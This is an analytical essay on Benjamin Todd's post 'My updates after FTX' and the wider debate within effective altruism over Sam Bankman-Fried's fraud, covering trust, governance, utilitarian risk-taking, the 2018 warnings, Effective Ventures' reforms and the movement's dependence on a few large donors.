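# Benjamin Todd's "My updates after FTX" and the debate over effective altruism's strategy

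## What happened at FTX, and what Todd thought caused it

Effective altruism (EA) is a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and the community that grew up around those ideas. Its members, who often call themselves EAs, work mainly on global poverty, animal welfare and existential risk, meaning threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Many of them accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity that is one of EA's best-known organisations. One path it recommended was earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income.

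Sam Bankman-Fried became the most famous person to follow that path. Émile Torres, a philosopher and one of EA's harshest critics, tells the story in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026). In 2012 Bankman-Fried had lunch with William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of the movement, who persuaded him to earn to give. He took a job at the trading firm Jane Street and later worked at MacAskill's Centre for Effective Altruism. He then co-founded two cryptocurrency companies, the trading firm Alameda Research and the exchange FTX. The FTX Foundation became a major funder of EA projects. 80,000 Hours featured him on its website as a positive example of earning to give, and now says that featuring him was a mistake.

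FTX collapsed in November 2022, after it came out that Alameda held a large part of its assets in FTT, a token issued by FTX. FTX had less than $1 billion in liquid assets against $9 billion in liabilities, according to *FTX collapse*, a topic page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Bankman-Fried had promised customers that their money was safe while moving billions of it to Alameda and spending it on property, political contributions and investments. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to Neumeister's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026). A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024.

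An appeals court upheld Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction in June 2026. He applied for a presidential pardon that same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). He has since asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*.

Todd published *My updates after FTX* on the EA Forum on 31 March 2023, though he had written most of it in January. Bankman-Fried's trial was still months away, so Todd writes of "alleged" fraud throughout. He spoke for himself, not for 80,000 Hours. He lists 22 updates, then the views he had mostly not changed. An update is a change in how strongly someone believes something after new evidence. Todd warns that its direction depends on the starting point, so a reader who had always thought EAs reckless might reasonably move the other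 way.

Roughly, the earlier updates imply the later ones. If EA attracts some dangerous people, then it is unsafe to trust someone merely for being an EA, governance matters more, and recruiting for the community is worth less than it seemed. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether EA does attract such people.

### Dangerous people and aggressive optimizing

The first step in Todd's explanation is that EA may attract people who can do ambitious things but are also reckless, self-deluded, deceptive or ready to break norms. He already knew of this worry in theory, but before FTX such people seemed either to stay away or to meet enough resistance to contain them. He now thinks EAs should act as if such people make up more than 1% of the community.

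Todd does not derive the figure, which is high enough to matter even though it sounds low. If fifty people hold positions from which one reckless person could do serious damage, and each has an independent 1% chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one of them is reckless is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%.

One commenter on the post thought the community was reading too much into a single case. They argued that an $8 billion fraud by Bankman-Fried should change people's views about as much as learning that he had nearly committed one and failed only by chance, and far less than learning that eight EAs had each stolen $1 billion. Todd replied that a single instance of an event someone thought very unlikely can rightly shift their estimate a lot. That seems correct. He added that the other FTX founders had also professed support for EA, so there was more than one person to count. This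 argument is weaker, since they all worked with Bankman-Fried in the same business and are hardly independent cases.

The dangerous people Todd has in mind share a style he calls "aggressive optimizing". They are overconfident in a narrow personal view of the world and willing to act on it ambitiously, even if that breaks important norms. The willingness to act worries him more than the overconfidence. He wants people to develop radical views of their own, as long as they act cautiously. The style is worse when combined with self-delusion, or with a radical worldview that can encourage or excuse it. His examples of such worldviews include some kinds of EA, longtermism and utilitarianism, as well as radical socialism, deep ecology and protest movements that do not rule out violence.

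Todd is unsure whether the typical EA should moderate, because anyone serious about helping others will have to do some unusual things. He is concerned with the most extreme people. EA is about optimisation and rethinking ethics, so it would not be surprising if it attracted a few extreme optimisers who are happy to question ordinary norms. He attributes what the FTX founders did mainly to this type of personality, along with poor governance, a lack of regulation and ordinary human weakness. He says the ideas "played second fiddle", and suspects that critics dwell on them because they are more novel and interesting than character flaws.

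Todd's tenth update is that people should not do what seems clearly wrong to common sense, even if they think it could have a large benefit. He reasons that someone who looks only at consequences can question any norm, and that a small breach looks harmless. Because people can delude themselves and the stakes are enormous, he thinks they probably need norms simple enough to work as bright lines. He admits that the rule is hard to word, since it must also handle complex cases in which intuition is a poor guide.

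FTX, at least, is an easy case for the rule, because almost anyone can see that it is wrong to promise customers their deposits are safe and then take them, whatever good the money might do later. Bankman-Fried complained on appeal that the trial judge had kept out evidence that his investments were sound and that investors would get their money back in time. According to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), the judges answered that the fraud was complete once he transferred customers' money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he might return it.

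### What Todd still believed

In update 16, Todd separates the question of whether an idea is true from the question of whether promoting it is good for the world, since others may use an idea in ways its author never intended. He worried about the effects of EA's ideas but still believed them. He was unsure how far to take this worry, because people can use many ideas to excuse bad behaviour, and a policy of never spreading any of them seemed untenable to him.

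Todd uses "EA's core ideas" to mean values such as helping others, impartiality and thinking harder about what is true, and positions such as giving away 10% of one's income and doing more about existential risk. He gives two main reasons for keeping them. The first is that the FTX founders violated the community's values. The second is that the conduct of a few individuals is very little evidence about whether we should treat people more equally, or whether GiveWell, a research group that recommends cost-effective charities, has done its calculations correctly.

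The second reason is sound, but the first is less convincing. Any movement can disown its criminals by pointing out that they broke its rules, but this does not show that the movement's ideas played no part in the rule-breaking.

Todd thinks longtermism mattered even less to what happened, because Bankman-Fried would have built FTX without it and given the money to animal welfare. He says similar things about utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. But Bankman-Fried was a utilitarian before he was an EA, and Todd takes this as a reason to be more wary of building a community around utilitarianism than around EA. He still wants EAs to use numbers and thought experiments, where he thinks much of the value has been, but he thinks it is a mistake to take the results literally and then apply them with confidence.

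The most interesting of these non-updates concerns risk. A common complaint after the collapse was that EA had taught Bankman-Fried to gamble. The expected value of an action is the sum of its possible results, each weighted by its probability, and a risk-neutral person cares only about expected value. Risk neutrality, followed without limit, leads to the St Petersburg paradox. Suppose a gambler is repeatedly offered a bet that doubles all their money with probability 0.51 and otherwise leaves them with none. Each round raises their expected wealth by 2%, so a risk-neutral gambler never stops. After ten rounds, expected wealth is up by 22%, but the chance of having any money left is about 1 in 840.

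Todd replies that he knows of nobody else in EA who would happily take such gambles, so Bankman-Fried was not applying the community's views. Todd himself makes a much more limited claim, that a donor who is small relative to the causes they support can be closer to risk-neutral than a selfish person would be, provided that failure would not do great harm or set back the whole field. He notes that this reasoning favours GiveWell's charities, where the returns to extra money fall off less sharply than in longtermist ones. Bankman-Fried met neither condition, because he was a large donor and ran an exchange full of other people's money.

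He also argues that the fraud was a bad bet even by the founders' own standards. Let G be the good done if a fraud succeeds, L the harm done if it fails, and p the probability of success. The expected value, pG − (1 − p)L, is positive only when p exceeds L/(G + L). If failure would do three times as much harm as success would do good, the fraud needs a better than 75% chance of working. Todd thinks the authorities were likely to catch the founders and the damage was always going to be huge. If so, the founders' attitude to risk explains little, and it is harder to explain how they misjudged the bet so badly.

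I think the argument would be most vulnerable here if "their own lights" meant their beliefs as well as their values.

Bankman-Fried maintained on appeal that everyone would have recovered their money in time. He may have said this only for the court, but a person who sincerely believed it in 2022 would have put p close to 1, and the expected value would have come out positive. Someone who uses expected-value reasoning with wildly overconfident inputs can therefore conclude that they should commit fraud. Todd would call the overconfidence a personality flaw, and it fits his description of aggressive optimizing well. But the method doesn't protect against its user's overconfidence, which is a good argument for the bright line in update 10. Todd concedes that extreme views on risk may have helped the founders rationalise a bad decision.

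### The argument over "gung-ho" utilitarians

*My updates after FTX* annoyed several readers by suggesting that EA should be "less welcoming to proudly self-identified & gung-ho utilitarians", because they are more likely to be aggressive optimizers. A commenter named Cullen was unpersuaded, and argued that perhaps every ideology implies that the best thing to do is maximise the good as that ideology defines it. Cullen pointed to theists, Marxists and social justice advocates who act this way. Many people seek power with a callous disregard for law and social norms, and some of them will use moral language to justify themselves.

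Todd agreed that confidence and a strong willingness to act combine badly with many ideologies, but said that utilitarianism is much more explicit about maximising than most. He added that, at least on a superficial reading, it weakens the usual safeguards by letting the greater good override virtues, laws and moral rules. People who take up environmentalism, by contrast, don't normally conclude that only the environment matters and that they may in principle lie and cheat for it. Cullen granted that utilitarianism maximises more than the median ideology, but thought that other views had equally serious problems. For example, a duty-based ethics that aims to minimise rights violations can also justify some pretty extreme measures.

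An anonymous commenter then cited studies in which psychopaths disproportionately shared utilitarian intuitions, and inferred that utilitarian communities must contain more psychopaths. If 2% of the population are psychopaths, and psychopaths are twice as likely as others to be utilitarians, then about 4% of utilitarians will be psychopaths. Cullen called this "a meaningful update". Another commenter, Arepo, objected that psychopaths might have little interest in joining such a community, for instance because their IQs tend to be lower than those of utilitarians. The anonymous commenter answered that the IQ difference between psychopaths and other people is very small, about an eighth of a standard deviation. In the end, Arepo doubted that the number of psychopaths would rise in proportion, but accepted that there was reason for concern.

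The arithmetic is fine, but the premise does not follow from the studies. Research of this kind typically asks people whether they would harm one person to save several in an imaginary dilemma. Saying yes is very different from adopting utilitarianism as a philosophy, and even more different from joining EA. Todd drew on a psychological model that splits utilitarian thinking into two factors, impartial concern for everyone's welfare and willingness to harm some people to benefit more. He expected the second factor to be the source of the trouble.

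When asked whom he meant, Todd specified people with high confidence in utilitarianism and no qualms about putting it into practice. A commenter replied that someone with low confidence and plenty of qualms might still lie for the greater good, and would still be making the mistake of trusting a fragile calculation over a common-sense norm. Todd called the point interesting and admitted that he found the exact trait hard to pin down. Unless someone can describe aggressive optimizing independently of what Bankman-Fried did, nobody can screen for it, and Todd's explanation of the fraud comes close to describing the fraud again.

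### Were the ideas to blame?

Torres rejects all of this, and argues that "EA produced Sam Bankman-Fried" by teaching him that consequences matter more than integrity. MacAskill had defended working for what he called "immoral organizations" in order to give more to charity.

Torres has good evidence that EA shaped Bankman-Fried's career, but much less connecting EA with the decision to take customers' money. Many people have taken lawful jobs in industries they disliked and donated part of their salary, and Torres says nothing about the founders' reasoning when they went so much further. Todd's remark that Bankman-Fried was already a utilitarian helps EA's defence, though it reflects badly on utilitarianism.

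The two accounts are also closer than their tone suggests. Todd allows that extreme versions of EA's ideas attract dangerous people and may help them excuse what they do, so he gives the ideas a causal role, even if a secondary one. But he denies that this is a reason to think the ideas are false.

Toby Ord, a philosopher and another founder of EA, took a middle position in *Reflecting on the Last Year* (2023), his opening talk at an EA conference in the Bay Area. He stressed the differences between EA and utilitarianism and the importance of character. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that people of bad character who scale up their impact can do massive harm, and gave Bankman-Fried as an apparent example. He also argued against maximising itself, because fully pursuing a goal that is subtly wrong or incomplete will usually sacrifice something important that the goal left out.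 That objection applies even to people of excellent character, so here Ord is criticising an idea, whereas Todd mostly blames temperament.

80,000 Hours acted on both. In May 2023 it published a list of changes that Todd and two colleagues had made to many of its articles. They had added Bankman-Fried as a negative example to the article on earning to give, and expressed more scepticism about highly ambitious versions of that path. They had also added advice on avoiding accidental harm, and told readers more plainly to limit a plan's downsides before seeking its upsides. The charity toned down "maximise impact" in its marketing, and in its articles it began to write about doing "more good" instead of "the most good", or about doing good as one important goal among several. The staff did not fully agree on the details, but they generally thought it plausible that Bankman-Fried's embrace of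 naive maximising had contributed to the disaster. They stood by the vast majority of their earlier advice.

On 5 May 2023, Todd published *Some thoughts on moderation in doing good*, an article about how far people should act on what seems right to them when it looks extreme to others. He acknowledges that people who moderate too much will do nothing novel or ambitious, and that some of the people with the greatest impact in history, such as Galileo and the civil rights campaigners, met with hostility because they challenged entrenched views.

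Todd's case for moderation, as 80,000 Hours published it, starts from how little is settled about ethics or decision-making under uncertainty. Almost any moral view has bizarre implications if taken entirely literally. Todd gives the examples of a deontologist, who believes in strict moral duties and would not lie to save the world, and a deep ecologist, who thinks it would be better if humans died out. He lists utilitarianism alongside these views without giving it special status, which is closer to what Cullen had been saying. Todd adds that whichever view a person holds, the action that looks best to them probably has serious downsides they have not thought of.

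## Whom to trust, and how to govern

Todd's second update is to stop acting as if EAs were more trustworthy than average. He still thinks the typical EA probably is more trustworthy, because the movement attracts some very kind people of high integrity. But it also attracts plenty of people with ordinary pride and self-interest, and a minority who seem more likely than average to deceive. Since that minority is hard to identify, he assumes that anyone might be untrustworthy.

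These views are consistent, because a group can be more honest on average and still have a larger share of people who would commit serious fraud. Suppose one in three outsiders would pad an expense claim and one in 200 would commit a large fraud, while one in ten EAs would pad a claim and one in 100 would commit a large fraud. EAs would then be more honest on average, but giving a random EA control of a charity's bank account would carry twice the risk of a large fraud as giving it to a random outsider.

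Todd would still cooperate by default, but with checks and with ways to exclude dangerous people from influential positions ("trust, but verify"). One commenter replied that EA has much stronger norms of honesty than mainstream society, because its members readily admit mistakes and uncertainty. That may be true, but admitting uncertainty on a forum is weak evidence of whether someone will handle customers' deposits honestly.

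### Competence and deference

Todd also lowered his opinion of EAs' competence. He had treated financial success as a sign of it, and would not have predicted that anyone could deceive the community so thoroughly. He now assumes that EAs judge character and competence about as well as other people do. This applies most to those who knew Bankman-Fried best, though he doubts that many others would have done much better in their place. He speculates that many EAs are worse judges than average, because they project their own good intentions onto others. A commenter suggested that analytical people also discount their gut feelings. A few people had distrusted a dangerous EA the commenter knew but could not say why, and that EA went on deceiving the commenter for more than a year.

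The halo effect, the tendency to assume that someone impressive in one respect must be good in others, made things worse. Todd thinks it biased him, along with a wish to see EA "winning", and that others found FTX hard to criticise because it belonged to their own social group and criticism might hurt their careers. His rule of thumb is to increase scrutiny when someone on your own side seems to be doing unusually well. MacAskill remembers asking a successful crypto investor with no connection to EA about Bankman-Fried, whom the investor called "a god".

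The implications for EA's ideas are less clear. Todd mostly rejects the view that people should put less trust in EA's more unusual positions, though he feels pretty unsure. The argument is that if EAs were as easily deceived as professional investors and the media, their judgement may be no better on other subjects. Todd replies that it would make no sense to discount a pandemic researcher's warnings because the researcher had missed signs that their partner was cheating.

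The analogy works for the researcher, but it is less reassuring for people who believe the warning because they trust the researcher. Choosing whom to believe requires judging character and competence, which Todd has just rated EAs as average at. His practical advice deals with this problem better. He says people should not defer to someone solely for being an EA, but should look for specific expertise or evaluate the arguments directly. On matters outside EA's specialities, such as how to run an organisation or how likely a fraud is, he recommends using conventional wisdom, expert opinion or base rates.

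Todd also became less confident that the current community can carry out EA's practical work, especially work that needs operational skill or a lot of internal trust. One commenter objected that EA without the practical project would be neither effective nor altruistic. Todd replied that he wanted to make the project less ambitious until people were more competent, not abandon it.

### Boards, whistleblowers and character

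Todd's seventh update is that good people nearby will not necessarily stop a dangerous person, particularly a strong-willed one. FTX directly supports this. Three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, pleaded guilty and testified at his trial. MacAskill writes that everyone he had heard describe Singh said he seemed kind, thoughtful and honest.

Todd therefore thinks governance matters more, and wants larger organisations to have boards that actually try to evaluate the chief executive, with more junior members if the senior ones lack the time. He thinks there is a non-negligible chance that anyone with a lot of power and no oversight will eventually do wrong, even someone he agrees with. He suggests that EA charities might refuse donations from organisations without adequate governance. FTX would have failed such a test, since MacAskill later noted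 that it had no functioning board, risk department or chief financial officer. John J. Ray III, who took over as chief executive in the bankruptcy, said he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls", according to Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018*.

Todd would also like better ways to collect anonymous concerns and protect whistleblowers, though he concedes these probably would not have uncovered the fraud. British and American law already required whistleblower protection, and EA's community health team already had a form for anonymous concerns. His concession seems right, because according to the trial testimony, only Bankman-Fried and the three colleagues who pleaded guilty knew about it.

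Todd uses "character" to mean, at a minimum, someone's habits of behaviour. He thinks it matters more, and is harder to assess, than he had believed. He would therefore give more weight to small signs of dishonesty, share such concerns even if that means more gossip, and probably refuse to work with anyone with clear past breaches of integrity. He would also avoid plans that depend on people being unusually virtuous when the stakes are high.

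This makes him warier of affiliating with people in controversial industries, especially unregulated or booming ones. He is also more sceptical of strategies that place people in party politics or AI labs so they can make hard decisions at a crucial moment, although he would not rule them out. FTX's success had led him to think better of fast, chaotic and highly ambitious management, although it was only one example. He has now reversed that update.

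One commenter thought that screening for character was the wrong approach, because comparing a person with an ideal is much harder than comparing behaviour with a rule, and because screening does nothing about a bad actor who passes. The commenter would instead assume that anyone may act without integrity, and design systems that limit the damage. Another warned that manipulative people may be better than average at displaying virtue.

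Todd's estimate that more than 1% of the community is dangerous supports the objection to screening people for character. Imagine a screening process that catches 80% of dangerous people and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. If 1% of 1,000 applicants are dangerous, the process rejects eight of the ten dangerous people along with 99 harmless ones. Fewer than 8% of those rejected are dangerous, and the two dangerous people who get through now have a reputation for good character. These errors may still be acceptable when filling a handful of very powerful posts, but screening is a poor way to protect a whole community. Todd himself accepts much of this objection when he advises avoiding plans that rely on virtue.

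### Would more planning have helped?

Todd doubts that more scenario planning, which others called for, would have made much difference. It was already obvious that FTX might lose 90% of its value in a crypto slump, and he thinks things would probably have been OK if that had been all. People were surprised by the fraud, and by how everything was so entangled that it went to zero at once. In early 2022, about 40 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave FTX a 1% chance of defaulting on any customer funds that year. Todd adds that even a 10% estimate would have been hard to act on.

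At least one person had made such an estimate. A commenter on MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024) reported having predicted a 10% annual risk that customers would lose money in November 2021, and having lowered it to 5% in March 2022. The commenter had been thinking of hacks and investment losses, not fraud, and still lost some of their savings in the bankruptcy.

So planners probably would not have foreseen the fraud, but a charity can prepare to lose a donor without knowing why it will happen. Effective Ventures (EV) was the umbrella body that legally housed 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and about ten other projects. Zach Robinson, who became head of EV's American charity after the collapse, admits in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) that some of these projects spent money in 2022 that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet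 paid. EV also had no clear process for what to do if a project ran out of funds. Ordinary contingency planning would have helped with both problems.

### The warnings from 2018

Some readers thought Todd had left out the most important evidence. Shortly before he posted, TIME reported in *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* that people had been telling EA leaders since 2018 that Bankman-Fried was unethical, duplicitous and negligent as head of Alameda. Sources told TIME that the leaders played down the warnings and took his money anyway.

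Commenters pointed out that some of 80,000 Hours' staff had worked at Alameda and left. MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, who had both reportedly heard the concerns, also sat on the board that oversaw the charity. One commenter did not think its leaders should have foreseen a fraud of that scale, but thought Todd should have included any warnings they had heard in his account of lessons learned. Todd replied that the team was still discussing the matter and hoped to say more later. He personally wished he had done more to investigate what happened at Alameda.

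Another complaint concerned an interview on the charity's podcast that presented Bankman-Fried as a frugal man who drove a Corolla and slept on a beanbag. The commenter argued that 80,000 Hours had promoted him with untrue information, and that some senior EAs probably knew it was false. Rob Wiblin, the host, answered that he had believed press reports. Bankman-Fried had not contradicted them in the interview, though he mentioned that he liked "nice apartments". Wiblin could not remember anyone contacting him afterwards to correct him. He had been spending less time with people in EA and had last visited the San Francisco Bay Area in 2019. The commenter accepted this, but added that if the concerns had never reached such a prominent organisation, EA had a serious problem with passing on information.

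80,000 Hours added a new introduction to the interview in December 2022, according to the episode's page (80,000 Hours, 2022). By May 2023, it was vetting its case studies more thoroughly and had added advice on governance and accountability for influential people, according to 80,000 Hours (2023). In *Our mistakes*, staff also said they regretted parts of how they had handled the podcast. They did not explain on either page which of the 2018 warnings, if any, had reached the charity's leaders.

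By MacAskill's account, a group of Bankman-Fried's colleagues offered to buy him out early in 2018, when Alameda was losing money, and left when he refused. They described him to MacAskill as reckless, uninterested in management and unwilling to accept a lower return, preferring to double down. MacAskill later discounted their description for several reasons. The investor most closely involved in the dispute had kept some money in Alameda. The people who left had expected the firm to fail, and it had apparently succeeded. Some of them went on to trade on FTX or accept grants from its Future Fund, which financed projects to protect humanity's long-term future. In March 2023 another former employee, commenting on a private document that MacAskill later got permission to quote, wrote that their predictions had seemed so wrong that "I had just conceded epistemic defeat on this issue".

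This account is believable, but the reasoning has a gap. Alameda's success was good evidence against the prediction that it would fail, but hardly any evidence against the charge of dishonesty, since a dishonest trader can make money or lie about having made it. One commenter noticed that the complaints MacAskill recalls were all about competence, whereas TIME had reported explicitly ethical ones. In a 2018 document quoted by TIME, departing colleagues accused Bankman-Fried of misreporting numbers and predicted that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". Another commenter thought it meant little that former critics had come to support FTX, because by then FTX had the money.

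Those who left Alameda have a better defence than those who heard their complaints. In *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, an early employee points out that EAs who quit before FTX existed could not have known first-hand about its improper relationship with Alameda. But people could have decided against making Bankman-Fried a role model without foreseeing the fraud, if they had taken small concerns about character more seriously, as Todd now advises.

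### Karnofsky and MacAskill on responsibility

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, EA's largest funder, had some concerns about Bankman-Fried. He thought the situation was not his responsibility, because Open Philanthropy had no formal relationship with Bankman-Fried or FTX. He wishes he had reasoned that, because Bankman-Fried was becoming closely associated with EA, someone needed to find out whether this was bad and whether to keep a distance from him.

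Todd mostly asks how far individuals should trust one another, whereas Karnofsky's regret is about a job that nobody had. For example, the commenter who had forecast a 10% risk told one person about FTX's reckless spending and several other worries, but later found that this person had forgotten most of what they said, a problem that stricter personal standards of trust would not have fixed.

Karnofsky also differs from Todd about where the danger comes from. He was not surprised to find bad actors in EA, because he thinks every community has them, but he changed his view of how much harm a few can do. Like Todd, he had been drifting towards faster and less cautious work, partly because people at FTX seemed to succeed that way. He partly reversed course, but still favoured moving faster than he had about five years earlier.

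MacAskill's reflections changed over time. In 2023 he wrote that, even in hindsight, he did not think he had reason at the time to suspect the misuse of customers' money, though he wished he had been far less trusting. He would no longer infer integrity from signs of moral commitment such as veganism or a credible plan to give away a fortune. In 2024 he called Todd's post good, "though I don't agree with all of what he says". He did not list his disagreements, but at least two are apparent.

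Todd thinks the typical EA is more trustworthy than average and a minority is less trustworthy. MacAskill assumes by default that EAs are about average for their demographic, including in how likely they are to commit crimes. He also puts more weight on incentives than on character, since people who commit white-collar crimes often had good reputations beforehand. He thinks pooling everyone's opinions of Bankman-Fried might have helped a bit, but knowing how badly FTX was governed would have helped a lot more. MacAskill has the better argument on this point, because people who knew Bankman-Fried disagreed about his character for years, while anyone who asked could have learned whether FTX had a chief financial officer.

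MacAskill also thinks EAs now need to follow ordinary norms more strictly than other people. If everyone drives at 35 miles an hour in a 30 zone, EAs should drive at 30. A commenter replied that most EAs had been driving at 35 while Bankman-Fried did 60, and that the lesson was to learn to stop him. The commenter's account seems closer to what went wrong, because everyone else's scrupulousness did not restrain FTX.

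### What Effective Ventures changed

Effective Ventures (EV) commissioned the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people, read tens of thousands of documents and found nothing to suggest that EV's staff or trustees had known of the fraud, according to EV's December 2023 *EV updates*. Jason Halperin, the former federal prosecutor who led the inquiry, publicly confirmed that summary, but EV did not publish the details. EV paid the FTX bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

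The finding clears EV's staff of knowing about a crime, but it leaves open the critics' questions about who had heard the warnings and what they did about them.

In Robinson's account, EV's management had not kept up with its growth. Before the collapse, neither its British charity nor its American one had a chief executive. Volunteer boards made the decisions for about a dozen projects, and in mid-2022 the only in-house lawyer had just started. EV then hired chief executives and a legal team, tightened its financial controls and improved its protection for whistleblowers. It also replaced every member of both boards and made integrity a much more explicit criterion for new members. EV now checks the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000, and keeps a list of people whose money it will not take.

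These reforms are close to what Todd had asked for, but Robinson doubts that the donor checks would have exposed FTX. The screening tool relies mainly on existing legal investigations and reports of misconduct, so it can easily miss a fraudster who hasn't been caught. He thinks exposing the fraud would have taken at least a financial audit by experts. The boards' most drastic decision was to close EV and turn its projects into independent organisations, so that one project's legal troubles would no longer endanger all the others.

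In April 2024, a former member of the American board disclosed that they had resigned over significant disagreements with the board and EA's leaders, particularly about how both had acted before and after the FTX crisis. The former member still worried that the community was not on track to learn the right lessons.

Robinson argues against a further, public investigation because investigators would have to promise confidentiality to learn anything new, but would have to publish what they learned to restore trust. Insiders would lack credibility, and outsiders would struggle to understand the community. The Mintz inquiry and related work had already cost more than $750,000 in legal fees. These are real difficulties for an investigator, but an organisation could still describe what it had been told. For example, 80,000 Hours could, without hiring anyone, explain which warnings reached its leaders.

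Legal caution kept people quiet for a long time. EV restricted what its staff could say about FTX, and Mintz told MacAskill that it might consider resigning from the inquiry if he published a post he had drafted. The advice may well have been sound, since a careless remark could have exposed a dozen projects to lawsuits. But the silence left members with little information for deciding whether to trust their leaders again.

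### Trust inside the movement

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that surveys the EA community, found in December 2022 that about 30% of respondents had substantially lost trust in EA's leaders. Respondents' satisfaction with the community had dropped by between half a point and one point out of ten. That drop is larger than it may sound, because answers normally cover only part of the scale. People who score a community at three out of ten tend to leave and stop answering its surveys. Among the 951 people with scores for both before and after FTX's collapse, 43% became less satisfied and 4% became more satisfied.

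The wider public barely noticed. In another Rethink survey, only 18 of the 233 Americans who had heard of EA mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what EA meant or where they had heard of it. That question would miss people who thought worse of EA but didn't say so, but the contrast with the movement's own members is still striking.

It also supports an argument that a former CEA employee made in May 2026. In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, hbesceli (2026) writes that CEA's strategy treats FTX largely as brand damage to be repaired through better communications. hbesceli argues that FTX also happened within EA, whose leaders had supported and celebrated Bankman-Fried, and that the loss of trust was at least partly warranted. EA should therefore become more trustworthy by improving its governance, transparency and accountability. hbesceli would put this work ahead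 of growth and brand recovery, because nobody can work everything out alone and members have to rely on one another's judgement.

Tristan Katz, who disagreed with most of the essay, accepted this part and wanted more accountability from EA's leaders. James Herbert cited survey data from 2024 in which overall satisfaction had stayed stable, though longer-standing members were less satisfied. Satisfaction is an imperfect guide to trust, because people can enjoy a community without trusting its leaders.

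Shelby McIntyre, who worked at CEA in 2024 and 2025, was not sure what else people expected of the leaders, and suggested that at some point EA had to accept that there had been one bad actor and move on. But three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues pleaded guilty. The leaders who had heard the warnings were not criminals, and excluding one bad actor would not have changed how they responded.

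## Dependence on a few large donors

EA lost a great deal of money as well as trust when FTX failed. In July 2021, while FTX was booming, Todd estimated in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* that donors had committed $46.1 billion to EA's causes, though he warned that the figure could easily be off by $10 billion. He attributed $22.5 billion to Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and $16.5 billion to the FTX team. He attributed the remaining $7.1 billion to everyone else, including GiveWell's other donors and the members of Giving What We Can, who pledge a share of their income.

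Two fortunes therefore made up 85% of the total. At the time Todd was more interested in what he called a "funding overhang", meaning that EA had too few people able to use its money well. He illustrated this with figures he described as "semi-made-up". In his example, EA had $10 billion and 2,500 people in 2015, and donors wanted to employ 30% of them at $100,000 each, which would cost $75 million a year. Todd assumed that invested money can pay out 2% a year forever, so $10 billion would yield $200 million a year, leaving an overhang of $125 million. With $50 billion and 7,500 people in 2021, the annual income would be $1 billion, the wages $225 million and the overhang $775 million.

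Todd didn't think the surplus was wasted, since donors could invest it or hire people outside EA. But he thought EA was short of people who could run large projects or evaluate grants, at least in longtermism and movement building. He would typically have preferred one more person who was a good fit for such a job to a new donor giving $3 million a year, and often to one giving $10 million.

Todd saw some of the danger. He wrote that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value, and that its founders could not sell much of their stake without crashing the price. He also warned that EA's combined portfolio was heavily weighted towards Facebook and FTX. He estimated that FTX shares and the cryptocurrency Ethereum were about five times as volatile as Facebook shares, and so accounted for most of the portfolio's risk. He advised EAs to put their own savings elsewhere. But he counted the FTX stake at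 close to its full value. The 80% fall he had warned about would have cut his total to about $33 billion.

### The errors Todd found in his estimate

In a comment under *My updates after FTX*, Todd listed several things he should have been able to work out beforehand. He should have halved the private valuations of start-ups, especially where the founders hold most of the shares. He should have expected FTX and Alameda to fail together, and given more weight to the chance that both would go to zero. He should also have discounted the assets further or advised waiting before spending them, because they were volatile and the community was averse to risk.

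Todd also should have measured growth from one market peak to the next, or from one low to the next. If an asset grows by 10% a year on average but costs twice as much in a boom as in a slump, then over two years from a slump to a boom its price multiplies by 1.1 × 1.1 × 2 = 2.42, which looks like growth of 56% a year. Todd knew at the time that crypto was in a huge boom.

Todd concluded that EA should have planned for slower growth and a portfolio one-third to one-half the size he had estimated. For the 2021 total, that means $15 billion to $23 billion. In his worked example, the overhang would then have been between $75 million and $235 million a year, possibly smaller than in 2015.

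Hindsight probably explains part of the size of this correction. Halving the FTX stake removes only about $8 billion, and removing all of it still leaves nearly $30 billion. To reach $23 billion, Todd also has to discount Moskovitz's fortune, by an amount he doesn't give in his list. Even the current size of that fortune was uncertain. Todd had used Forbes's estimate, but Moskovitz said in November 2022 that it was about half of Bloomberg's and that Bloomberg's was close, according to Sempere in *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding*.

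Todd thought that even a corrected estimate of the community's capital would have left spending well below target, but this depends on which end of his range, $15 billion or $23 billion, is right. In 2020, the median participant at a meeting of EA leaders thought the community should donate 3% of its capital a year, and Todd put actual donations at about $420 million. The 3% target would be $690 million at the top of his range but only $450 million at the bottom.

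### What an extra donation was worth

In update 12, Todd estimates that EA's capital had fallen about threefold since the summer of 2022, while the value of an extra donation had only doubled. That value rose by a smaller factor because it also depends on future donations. The funding bar, the minimum cost-effectiveness a project must reach for a funder to support it, had also doubled.

If capital falls from $45 billion to $15 billion, and future donors will bring another $15 billion either way, total resources fall from $60 billion to $30 billion. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total resources, it doubles. Todd doesn't show his working, but on this simple model his answer requires future donations about as large as the remaining capital. That assumption was quite optimistic, given that prosecutors had just charged the movement's second-largest donor with fraud.

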